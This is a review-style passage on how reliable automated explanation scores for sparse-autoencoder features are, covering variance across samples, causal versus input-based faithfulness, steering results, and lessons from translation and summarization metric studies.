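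With a shift of variance $\sigma_c^2$ between runs, and noise of variance $\sigma_e^2$, Liljequist and colleagues show that the one-way formula estimates

$$\text{ICC}(1) \approx \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_c^2/k}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2-\sigma_c^2/k}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between features. The published averages and standard deviations for simulation on Pythia give a $\sigma_c^2$ of about 0.057 and a $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2$ of about 0.072. Putting these and the ICC of −0.021 into the formula gives a $\sigma_b^2$ of about 0.009. The consistency ICC, $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2)$, is then about 0.12, assuming that every feature has a score in every draw. The same calculation gives 0.12 for purity on Pythia, and 0.04 for simulation and 0.01 for purity on Apertus. These are still very poor, so the main finding survives, but the rankings weren't worse than chance.

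The shift also affects how to interpret one of the paper's most striking examples, feature 2208 of the Pythia SAE. Its explanations were nearly identical in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729, 0.498, −0.008 and −0.177. Van der Ben and colleagues rightly conclude that changes in the explanation can't be the cause, and that checking whether explanations are similar won't reveal unstable scores. But four of the five scores are within 0.1 of the average for their draw, so apart from draw 1, this feature's score mostly moved with all the others.

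The simulation results may not apply to the original method either. The paper describes predictions for each token, but under the printed prompt the scorer gives one number per text. A correlation over 20 of these numbers has a standard error of about 0.2 when the true value is low, so large swings are likely. Bills and colleagues' procedure pools many more predictions.

### When a different score is the right answer

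A feature's score should change between text collections if the feature itself behaves differently in them. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a different, clear meaning in each of three collections. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia they described events on particular dates, and in novels they described people taking out or handling objects. Across 25 neurons and four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

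This happens partly because each collection covers only a small part of possible English. The strongest sentences in one collection may activate the neuron much less than those in another. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top ten often have something in common even if it isn't what the neuron responds to. Random combinations of neurons produced patterns about as often as single neurons did.

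Feature 63699 of the Apertus SAE is a similar case. Its explanation was about headings when the corpus was the Pile, physical properties for C4, the attribution of statements for Wikipedia and assembly language for GitHub. The simulation scores were 0.68, 0.77, 0.82 and 0.82. Van der Ben and colleagues present this as an example of stability. The scores are fairly stable, but the four explanations have almost nothing in common, so at least three of them must be incomplete. A reader who looked only at the scores would miss this, so it is useful to compare the explanations from different corpora as well.

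Van der Ben and colleagues accept that low ICCs across corpora may partly reflect real specialization, but argue that noise must also play a part, because the ICC is poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. That seems right, although changing the corpus also changes the sample of texts, so the comparison includes much of the noise that a new draw would cause. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. For scores, it would also help to draw several samples from each corpus. A feature that scores well in every draw from Wikipedia and badly in every draw from GitHub is probably specialized.

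### Pipeline choices against SAE design

Van der Ben and colleagues compared the sources of variation using a variance decomposition. They modeled each score as an overall average plus separate random contributions from the feature, the corpus, the draw and other sources, and estimated the variance $\sigma_f^2$ of each contribution. Source $f$ accounts for a share $\sigma_f^2/\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ of the total variance. They included three SAE designs per model: a standard SAE, BatchTopK (which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones).

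The corpus, draw, explainer and wording together outweighed the design for all four scores on both models. Design contributed at most 2 percent on Pythia and at most 15 percent on Apertus, for detection, where the corpus contributed 46 percent. The paper's text and appendix differ on some of these figures, but the conclusion is the same either way. For example, the draw's share for simulation on Pythia is 59 percent in one and 50 percent in the other.

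These are the appendix's shares for Pythia, next to the range of average scores in each experiment:

| What changed | Simulation: share | Simulation: averages | Detection: share | Detection: averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 38% | 0.567 to 0.705 | 60% | 0.655 to 0.688 |
| Draw | 50% | −0.124 to 0.522 | 20% | 0.611 to 0.629 |
| Explainer | 5% | 0.740 to 0.753 | 11% | 0.637 to 0.643 |
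| Paraphrase | 4% | 0.634 to 0.670 | 8% | 0.660 to 0.671 |
| SAE design | 2% | 0.602 to 0.756 | 1% | 0.657 to 0.678 |

The shares add up to about 100 percent without counting differences between features, so they compare the sources with one another and aren't shares of all the variance. The shares also don't seem to measure every source in the same way. For detection, average scores differed about as much between designs as between draws, yet the draw's share is 20 percent and the design's is 1 percent. The likely reason is that a new draw raises some features' scores and lowers others', and these changes count towards the draw's share. Different SAEs have no features in common, so the design's share can reflect only differences in average scores.

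The finding is therefore strong for selecting single features but weaker for comparing SAEs by their averages. For those averages, the design mattered about as much as the corpus for simulation, and more than the explainer or the wording. The study had only three designs per model, so design could matter more or less with others.

Even an average over many features can differ between experiments. On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE with the Pile and Gemini Flash averaged 0.617 on detection in the explainer experiment and 0.703 in the paraphrase experiment. That gap is slightly larger than the largest one between SAE designs on the same model (0.618 and 0.700). The two experiments may have included different proportions of features with fewer than ten active texts. Someone comparing two papers could easily mistake a gap like this for progress in SAE design.

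The study used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, so it can't show how much variation a different scorer would add. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out more generally that using one judge with one prompt provides no variation from which to estimate the judge's reliability.

### The ceiling on agreement

Noise weakens correlations in a predictable way. Krajcsi gives the formula, which goes back to Spearman:

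$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Here $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, such as their ICCs. Since $r_{\text{true}}$ can't exceed 1, the square root is a ceiling on the observed correlation. Detection on Pythia has a reliability of 0.178 across draws. If human ratings of the same features have a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.178 \times 0.8}$, or about 0.38. In a study with one draw per feature, the correlation would then exceed 0.38 only by chance, even if detection measured exactly what people rate. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.35 might call the score nearly worthless, even though 0.35 is close to the ceiling.

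Averaging over $m$ draws raises the reliability, provided that the errors in different draws are independent:

$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The table applies both formulas to the published ICCs for detection, again assuming 0.8 for the human ratings. The improvement is calculated, and nobody has yet measured it on feature scores.

| Draws averaged | Pythia: reliability | Pythia: ceiling | Apertus: reliability | Apertus: ceiling |
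| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between detection scores and human ratings, which is above the ceiling for one draw. This is possible because they generally used 200 test texts per feature instead of 20, and a different pool of features. If human ratings have a reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.59 requires the scores to have a reliability of at least about 0.44. Using ten times as many texts should raise reliability about as much as using ten draws, which would be more than enough.

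In van der Ben and colleagues' experiment, each draw had its own explanation, so an average over draws measures how well the explainer tends to describe the feature. To score one explanation more precisely, researchers would have to keep it fixed and change only the test texts between draws.

Repeating the same questions removes only the randomness in the scorer's answers, so it can't replace testing on new texts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put each question to language-model judges 50 times and found that the gain from combining answers shrank beyond about 20 trials. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that recur in every draw. If random inactive texts never reveal that an explanation is too broad, its average score over 20 draws will be very repeatable but too high.

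### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check to run before attributing a difference in scores to the SAEs. Researchers repeat the scoring several times while changing one factor. By default this is the random draw, because it is the easiest to repeat and often the most unstable. To meet this minimum requirement, the scores need an ICC of at least 0.5 and a top-$k$ lift of at least 2.

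The threshold for lift is very low. With 250 features, two top-ten lists that share a single feature have a lift of 2.6. Detection on Pythia passed this part of the check across draws, with a lift of 2.09, even though its lists shared less than one feature on average. The number of shared features is easier to interpret and takes no extra work to report. The ICC threshold is stricter, but a score that ranks features well can fail the one-way version just because its average shifts between runs. Reporting each run's average, with both the agreement and the consistency ICC, would show when this happens.

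Their checklist asks every paper to report:

- the name, size and domain of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the top-$k$ lift

The list omits the scorer and its prompt, which van der Ben and colleagues held fixed. It also omits the number and source of the inactive texts. Another team would need all of these to reproduce a score.

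## High scores and the feature's causal role in the model

An explanation can predict a feature's activations perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when someone changes the feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal case, restated here with words. Suppose two features are active only on "Tuesday", always equally strongly, and the later layers of the model read only the second one. "The word 'Tuesday'" is then a perfect explanation of the first feature, and the model's output rises and falls with that feature's activation. But turning the first feature up or down doesn't change the output.

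Real features can come close to this. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov describe a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that is active mostly on "primary" and its variants. They steered the model by amplifying the feature's activation. With moderate amplification the model wrote an ordinary sentence about a teacher, and with strong amplification it repeated "school" over and over. Apparently the later layers use the feature to detect that the current word is "primary", and they predict what usually follows. The feature does affect the output, but someone who read the explanation "the word 'primary'" as a prediction of that effect would expect the wrong word.

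### The first check on high-scoring neurons

Huang and colleagues made the first systematic check of what a high score guarantees. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the explanation. A neuron counted as active if its activation was above zero. On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so about a third of the words that fit the explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the words that activated it did not fit the explanation.

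| | GPT-4's explanation: F1 | Random pairing: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One neuron | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| One neuron, with a probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 16 neurons, with a probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

In the random pairings, the explanation belonged to a different neuron. The linear probe learns how to combine the activations and where to set the threshold. With 16 neurons, it works almost as well on random ones, so its F1 of 0.73 is weak evidence that GPT-4 found the right neurons. The clearest comparison uses one neuron and no probe. The explanations are informative, but much less accurate than you would expect from scores of 0.8, partly because top-and-random sampling rarely reveals that an explanation is too broad.

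Some errors show what the explainer missed. One neuron was explained as "days of the week", but it was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and was usually inactive on days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron was explained as representing small or minor changes, but it was about as active on words for big or major ones.

The second test checked whether the neurons affect the model's output. GPT-2 XL correctly continues "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a set of neurons represents the year, then giving those neurons the values they had for 2000 while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Huang and colleagues built two such tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and measured how often the swap produced the expected answer across 256 pairs of inputs per task.

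This test used the neurons of a layer or group of layers instead of the same 300 neurons. For each concept, the researchers ranked the neurons by the score of their explanation, and swapped the top 1 percent, 6 percent and so on up to all of them. They compared this with swapping randomly chosen neurons and the neurons whose activations best separated the concept's words from other words in the test inputs. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones. Numbers were the exception, but even there the neurons chosen by activation did far better. In the first layer, the top 20 percent by activation accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

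Choosing neurons by their activations succeeded, even though this method also uses only what the neurons respond to. That complicates the reading of these results, which are often cited as evidence that input-based explanations miss causal roles. The explanations may have fallen short more because they described inputs badly, or covered too few neurons, than because they described inputs at all. For instance, only 0.3 percent of all the explanations concerned time expressions, so in a set of even 1 percent of the neurons, most would usually be ones that GPT-4 had explained as something else.

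GPT-2 XL is also an old model, from 2019. The explanations date from 2023 and describe only plain neurons. Since then, explainers have improved and most of this research has moved to SAE features. Researchers have also started to explain how features affect the output and to test explanations by steering.

### Explanations written from effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the usual explanations, based on a feature's strongest-activating texts, with two kinds based on its effects. For the first kind, they took the vector $v_f$ that the feature adds to the model's activations and passed it directly through the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every token:

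$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The explainer gets the 50 tokens with the highest scores in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest, and describes what they have in common. This takes one matrix multiplication and ignores the layers between the feature's layer and the output. For the second kind, which takes those layers into account, the researchers fixed the feature at a high value while the model processed 32 random texts, and gave the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

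They tested every explanation in two ways. In the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The explanation passed if the first five had a higher average activation than the other five. The output test used the same three-way choice as *SAEExplainer*, in which a judge has to pick the texts produced by amplifying the feature.

These are the percentages of SAE features that passed in each of three groups. The SAEs work either on the output of the model's MLP layers or on the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to.

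| SAE features | Test | From inputs | From the direct projection | From token changes | From inputs and token changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 65.8 |
| | output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 48.9 |
| GPT-2 small, residual | input | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 58.8 |
| | output | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | input | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 51.1 |
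| | output | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 40.3 |

Explanations from inputs are clearly better on the input test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that explanations from effects generally do better on the output test. This was true for residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, where explanations from effects scored 56.5 and 54.9 percent against 49.2 for explanations from inputs, but the differences in this table are within or close to the margins of error of two to three points. In two of the three groups, explanations from inputs scored well above the 33 percent expected from guessing. An explanation of what activates a feature therefore often contains some information about what the feature does, though it still fails the output test about half the time or more.

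The researchers also compared the two types of explanation by hand for 100 Gemma features, using the direct projection to explain effects. The explanations were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, the effect was a more general version of the input, and for another 23 percent, the two explanations described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13 percent, the explanations had no clear relation. The sample included only explanations that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

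One of their features shows why it can help to explain both what activates a feature and how it affects the model's output. The feature is active on text about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the two explanations suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

### Input scores and effect scores side by side

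Paulo and colleagues proposed a score for explanations of effects. A language model reads some text that the network wrote while the researchers were changing the feature, and some that it wrote normally. The score is how much more probable the explanation $z$ becomes after the changed text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{changed text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

Changing a feature strongly enough can make the model repeat one word, an effect that is very easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how much the change shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Real explanations of SAE features scored higher than randomly assigned explanations and explanations of features from an SAE with random weights.

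In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, this score had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing. The two scores tested different explanations of each feature, since fuzzing used one written from inputs and the new score used one written from effects. The correlation therefore means that features with a poor input-based explanation tended to have a slightly better effect-based one, not that explanations with high fuzzing scores predict effects badly. A feature with a low fuzzing score may still be meaningful, so that score alone is a poor reason to discard it.

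Arad and colleagues gave 6,800 features from all layers of two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that the direct projection ranks highest. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest-activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how probable the best-placed of the 20 becomes when the researchers amplify the feature after the words "In my experience,". In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and few features scored high on both.

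The input score, though, measures whether a feature promotes the words that activate it, not how well an explanation describes when it is active. A late feature that is active on "her" and promotes "hair" would get an input score of zero, even though "the word 'her'" could be a perfect explanation of when it is active. The finding that features rarely promote the words that activate them is a good reason not to read an input-based explanation as a description of effects, but it doesn't show that features with strong effects are hard to explain from their inputs.

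The output score is useful for steering a model. Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times better on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Most of that improvement depends on comparing their results with the benchmark's published ones. In their own runs, the steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (a factor of 1.2).

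### Whether SAEs with higher scores steer better

The largest direct comparison is by Wang and colleagues, who trained 90 SAEs in October 2025 across three models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels, from about 50 to 820 active features per token. They gave each SAE an interpretability score from SAEBench, averaged over 1,000 features, and a steering score from AxBench, based on 100 of those features. The steering score is the harmonic mean of three ratings that a judge gives each text, each from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently.

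Kendall's correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval from 0.159 to 0.419. If there were no ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. Comparing only SAEs that shared a design, a sparsity level or a model lowered the average correlation to 0.25. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and −0.05 among the densest, though each group had only 15 SAEs.

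The association is real but weak, perhaps partly because of the low steering scores, which averaged between 0.13 and 0.17 on each model. A text scores zero if any of its three ratings is zero, and at least 1 otherwise, so at most about one text in six scored above zero. With so few successes, differences between SAEs are hard to measure. The comparison is also between whole SAEs, so it can't show whether high-scoring features within one SAE steer better than low-scoring ones.

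Wang and colleagues then selected the features that changed the model's next-token confidence most when amplified. This raised steering scores by a factor of roughly two or more, and they report that the link with interpretability disappeared, with a correlation of −0.069. But this second correlation uses the percentage *gain* from selection instead of the steering score. Suppose selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100 percent and the other's is 200 percent. The result therefore shows that interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selection, but it doesn't show that interpretability is unrelated to how well the selected features steer.

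### Why activations alone can't settle it

Better explanations or larger samples of text might strengthen the association, but they can't guarantee it. In the "Tuesday" example, the two features have activations $(x_1, x_2)$ that are always equal. Here are three ways in which the output could depend on them:

| Output | When both are 0 | When both are 1 | Effect of raising only $x_1$ by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
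| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $5x_1 - 4x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 5 |

All three give the same outputs on every natural text, so no statistic calculated from those texts can tell them apart. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary on natural texts, the observed activations and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless one assumes more about the network.

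They discuss scores for finding the features behind a behavior, such as the correlation between a feature's activation and the model's answer, rather than explanation scores. The argument is even simpler for explanation scores, because detection, fuzzing and simulation never involve the later layers. Replacing those layers would leave every score unchanged, even if it changed the features' effects.

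Researchers who have the model's weights can calculate the missing information from the gradient, which gives the change in output for a very small change in each activation and takes one backward pass to compute. Guo and colleagues compared it with a linear probe, which predicts the effect from how activations and outputs vary together. On four pairs of models and SAEs, the median effect calculated from the gradient was 2.8 to 4.6 percent of the effect the probe predicted. When the researchers switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of the cases where the output changed, and the probe did so in 17 to 35 percent. The probe scored below chance partly because it uses only the last token. If a feature isn't active there, the probe predicts no change, which counted as wrong.

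The gap between a feature's score and its causal role also affects which features people would choose. One method ranked features for Gemma's completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration. However, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that selecting the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to choose features for steering.

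### What a score has to answer for

Researchers disagree about whether this counts against the scores. Some hold that an input-based score only has to support an input-based claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues set different standards of evidence for different claims, which fits this position. For a claim about a feature's meaning, the strongest evidence is that the explanation holds up against counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. A claim about the feature's role in the model's computation needs a targeted intervention with the predicted effect, and preferably tests of other ways the model could have produced the same behavior.

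The other position is that calling an explanation "faithful" makes a stronger claim. Huang and colleagues want explanations to be faithful to how the model "actually reasons and behaves", and Gur-Arieh and colleagues think a faithful description has to cover both the inputs and the effects. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use the word differently in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*. They call an SAE faithful if replacing the model's activations with the SAE's version preserves the model's predictions, and they explicitly leave out the causal role of single features.

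The first position seems right about the scores themselves. "The word 'Tuesday'" accurately describes when the first feature is active, and a high score for that description isn't wrong because the feature has no effect. But this defense works only if people limit their claims to when the feature is active, and often they don't. Arad and colleagues note that researchers typically use activation-based explanations to choose features for steering. That use also requires a test on the output, such as FADE's steering-based measure, because a detection score measures only how well an explanation predicts when the feature is active.

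### What interventions can't settle

Intervening on a feature is the natural reference standard for causal faithfulness, but both positive and negative results can mislead. Switching off a feature that matters can leave a behavior unchanged if another active feature is enough to produce it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds that a model can read the same information at several tokens, so it may recover at one position what the researchers removed at another. The paper therefore steers features in both directions instead of switching them off.

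A steering mistake can also hide a feature's effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a study of small artificial SAEs, one learned feature pointed in the opposite direction to the true feature it matched. The first version of the steering code pushed it the wrong way, into a range where the output couldn't fall any further, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

An intervention can also produce an effect that the feature never has in normal use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues that a small example can reproduce. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but the later layers ignore it. A second coordinate affects the output but is 0 on all natural texts. A researcher believes that the diagonal direction between the two represents the concept. Copying the value along this direction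 from a text with the concept to one without it changes the activations from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes as predicted, but only because the second coordinate is now nonzero, which never happens on natural text.

Strong amplification carries a similar risk, because it creates activations unlike any the model normally produces. Guo and colleagues found that the gradient predicted the effect of steering well up to about a feature's maximum natural activation. At five times that level, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size for most features. Depending on the question, "the feature's effect" could reasonably mean its effect at natural levels or its effect under strong amplification.

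There is also the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. If researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's edited version, they remove this part too, and the measured effect combines both changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes. With $h$ for the original activations, $D$ for the decoder, and $z$ and $z'$ for the features before and after the edit, this gives

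$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Arad and colleagues instead passed on the SAE's full output, so their measured effects include some reconstruction error.

Finally, a feature may not have a single effect for an explanation to predict. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), earlier work found that the effects of steering vary between inputs and prompts, and sometimes go against the intended direction. An explanation could match the effects of interventions on one set of prompts but not on another. A causal reference for checking scores therefore has to specify the prompts, the type of intervention and its strength, and include the same intervention on random features for comparison.

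## Agreement when the things compared are close in quality

Researchers usually check a score once, on the explanations they have at the time, and then use it for years on better ones. Paulo and colleagues' comparison with human ratings dates from 2024 and covers 81 explanations. Explainers have improved since then, and the differences people want to measure can be very small. Even in that paper, the fuzzing scores for Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainers were 0.76 and 0.75. A correlation of 0.69 over a mixture of good and bad explanations doesn't show that fuzzing can distinguish two such explainers. Translation and summarization researchers have argued about the same problem, especially since 2019, but none of their figures come from feature explanations.

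### Falling correlations among the best translation systems

*Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) compared metrics with human ratings of 233 translation systems in 18 language pairs. BLEU had a correlation of 0.969 with the human ratings for English–German, but one very bad system produced much of that correlation. Among the top ten systems the correlation was below 0.5, and among the top six or four it was negative.

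The usual baseline metrics showed a similar decline in seven of the 18 language pairs. Ma and colleagues concluded that BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems. But the correlations did not decline strongly for English–Czech or English–Russian, and they improved for English–Chinese as the weaker systems were removed.

Chance has a large effect on these figures. If the scores of four systems are unrelated to their human ratings, and both are normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Even if the true correlation is 0.32, four systems will give a negative correlation about 30 percent of the time.

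### Disagreement between summarization metrics

Researchers tested summarization metrics against human ratings from 2008 and 2009, but newer systems wrote better summaries than the ones rated then. Nobody had rated the better summaries, so Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, checked whether the metrics at least agreed with one another about them.

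Peyrard used a search algorithm to produce about 160,000 summaries, ranging from random to nearly the best possible score on each metric. Summaries that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric formed a high-scoring group. ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences shared with a human summary, had a Kendall correlation of 0.87 with the similar metric JS-2 over all the summaries, but only 0.28 in the high-scoring group. Its correlation with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest shared sequence, fell from 0.71 to −0.19.

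Peyrard rejected the idea that a narrow range of scores could explain this. The high-scoring group covered 38 percent of the full range, yet the metrics agreed well on the old human-rated summaries, which covered only 35 percent.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the comparison with the range divided into equal thirds. These are some of the Kendall correlations on the 2008 and 2009 data:

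| Metrics | All summaries | Low third | Middle third | Top third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore and MoverScore | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-1 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Agreement was lower in every third than over the whole range, and the top third was never the worst of the three for any of the 15 pairs of metrics. On a second collection, of newer news articles, it was the worst for eight of the 15. Bhandari and colleagues concluded that the width of the range matters and its position has little effect. They suggest that summaries with similar scores are similar to each other and so are hard to rank. (They averaged only the statistically significant correlations, which probably makes all these figures somewhat too high.)

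That seems the better explanation, though it doesn't fully answer Peyrard's point about the old human-rated summaries. Part of the answer may be that both studies selected summaries by the metrics' own scores, which can create disagreement, while the old summaries were not selected this way. In Peyrard's high-scoring group, a summary with a low ROUGE-2 score could stay only if it scored highly on another metric. Bhandari and colleagues grouped summaries by their average over all the metrics, and among summaries with the same average, a higher score on one metric must come with a lower score on another.

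Human ratings of good summaries avoid this problem. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) collected such ratings for 25 recent systems. When they kept only the best few of all 25, every metric agreed less with the human ratings. But among systems that write new sentences, ROUGE-2 kept a high correlation however few systems remained, while among those that copy sentences from the article, the correlations of three ROUGE metrics rose as fewer systems remained. The groups were too small for significance tests.

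### Outliers

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the WMT19 data. They reasoned that if metrics fail on strong systems, their correlation with human scores should decline most clearly for language pairs whose best systems come close to human translators. Of the four such pairs, the correlation fell for two, stayed level for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

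Mathur and colleagues also replaced the shrinking group of top systems with a sliding window, which always contains the same number of systems and moves from the worst to the best. The correlations with human ratings showed no consistent trend as quality rose. With windows of four systems, they changed sharply from one window to the next. For German–English, the correlation of BLEU with human ratings was about 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and about −1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few for this method to show whether metrics get worse as quality rises.

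What they did find was a strong effect of outliers. Here is an invented example with eight explainers:

| Explainer | Human rating | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 0.55 |
| B | 68 | 0.82 |
| C | 69 | 0.79 |
| D | 70 | 0.78 |
| E | 71 | 0.81 |
| F | 72 | 0.83 |
| G | 73 | 0.78 |
| H | 74 | 0.81 |

The correlation is 0.97 with explainer A and exactly 0 without it. The score can recognize a terrible explainer and nothing else.

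To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues measure how far each human rating $s$ is from the median, in units that a few extreme values can't distort:

$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}\left(\left|s - \text{median}(s)\right|\right), \qquad z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}$$

They remove systems with $z$ above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example, the median is 70.5, the MAD is 2.97, and $z$ for explainer A is −13.7. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, $z$ would be −2.45, so A would stay in. No value in a sample of eight can be more than 2.475 standard deviations from the mean, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation.

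For English–Kazakh, removing two of the 11 systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. For English–German, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation for YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source instead of a reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, much like that of the invented score. YiSi-2 had looked almost as good as YiSi-1 before the removal, but YiSi-1's correlation fell only from 0.99 to 0.92.

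The rule for identifying outliers uses only the human ratings, because a system with an unusual metric score may have been scored very inaccurately, and removing it would hide the error. Even with this rule, removing outliers can still hide errors. For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the worst system too highly, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. It is therefore safer to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

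Comparisons of feature explanations can easily contain outliers, for example if they include random explanations or a very small model as a baseline. Such baselines are useful controls, but they shouldn't be included in the correlation meant to show how well the automated score ranks serious explainers.

### Differences of the size people report

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found, in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, that new summarization systems in the papers they surveyed improved on earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE points. They therefore computed Kendall's correlation between ROUGE and human ratings using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE scores were at most 0.5 apart. On two collections of human ratings, the correlation was 0.08 and 0.0, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. BERTScore's correlation in the first collection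 fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the closest fifth of the pairs.

A correlation of 0.08 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 54 percent. But the first collection has only 16 systems, so the closest fifth contains 24 pairs, of which the metric ordered 13 correctly. The true accuracy could easily be 40 or 70 percent. Deutsch and colleagues add that there may be too few human ratings to rank such similar systems correctly. They call the near-zero correlations their best estimates, but they don't think metrics are useless. Large differences in ROUGE tend to reflect real differences in quality, so a long series of small improvements in score probably adds up to better summaries, even if many of those improvements are illusory.

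The results for translation are similar. Mathur and colleagues looked at pairs of systems with a statistically significant BLEU difference. Human ratings showed no significant difference in more than half of the pairs that were up to 3 BLEU points apart, and in about a quarter of those 3 to 5 points apart.

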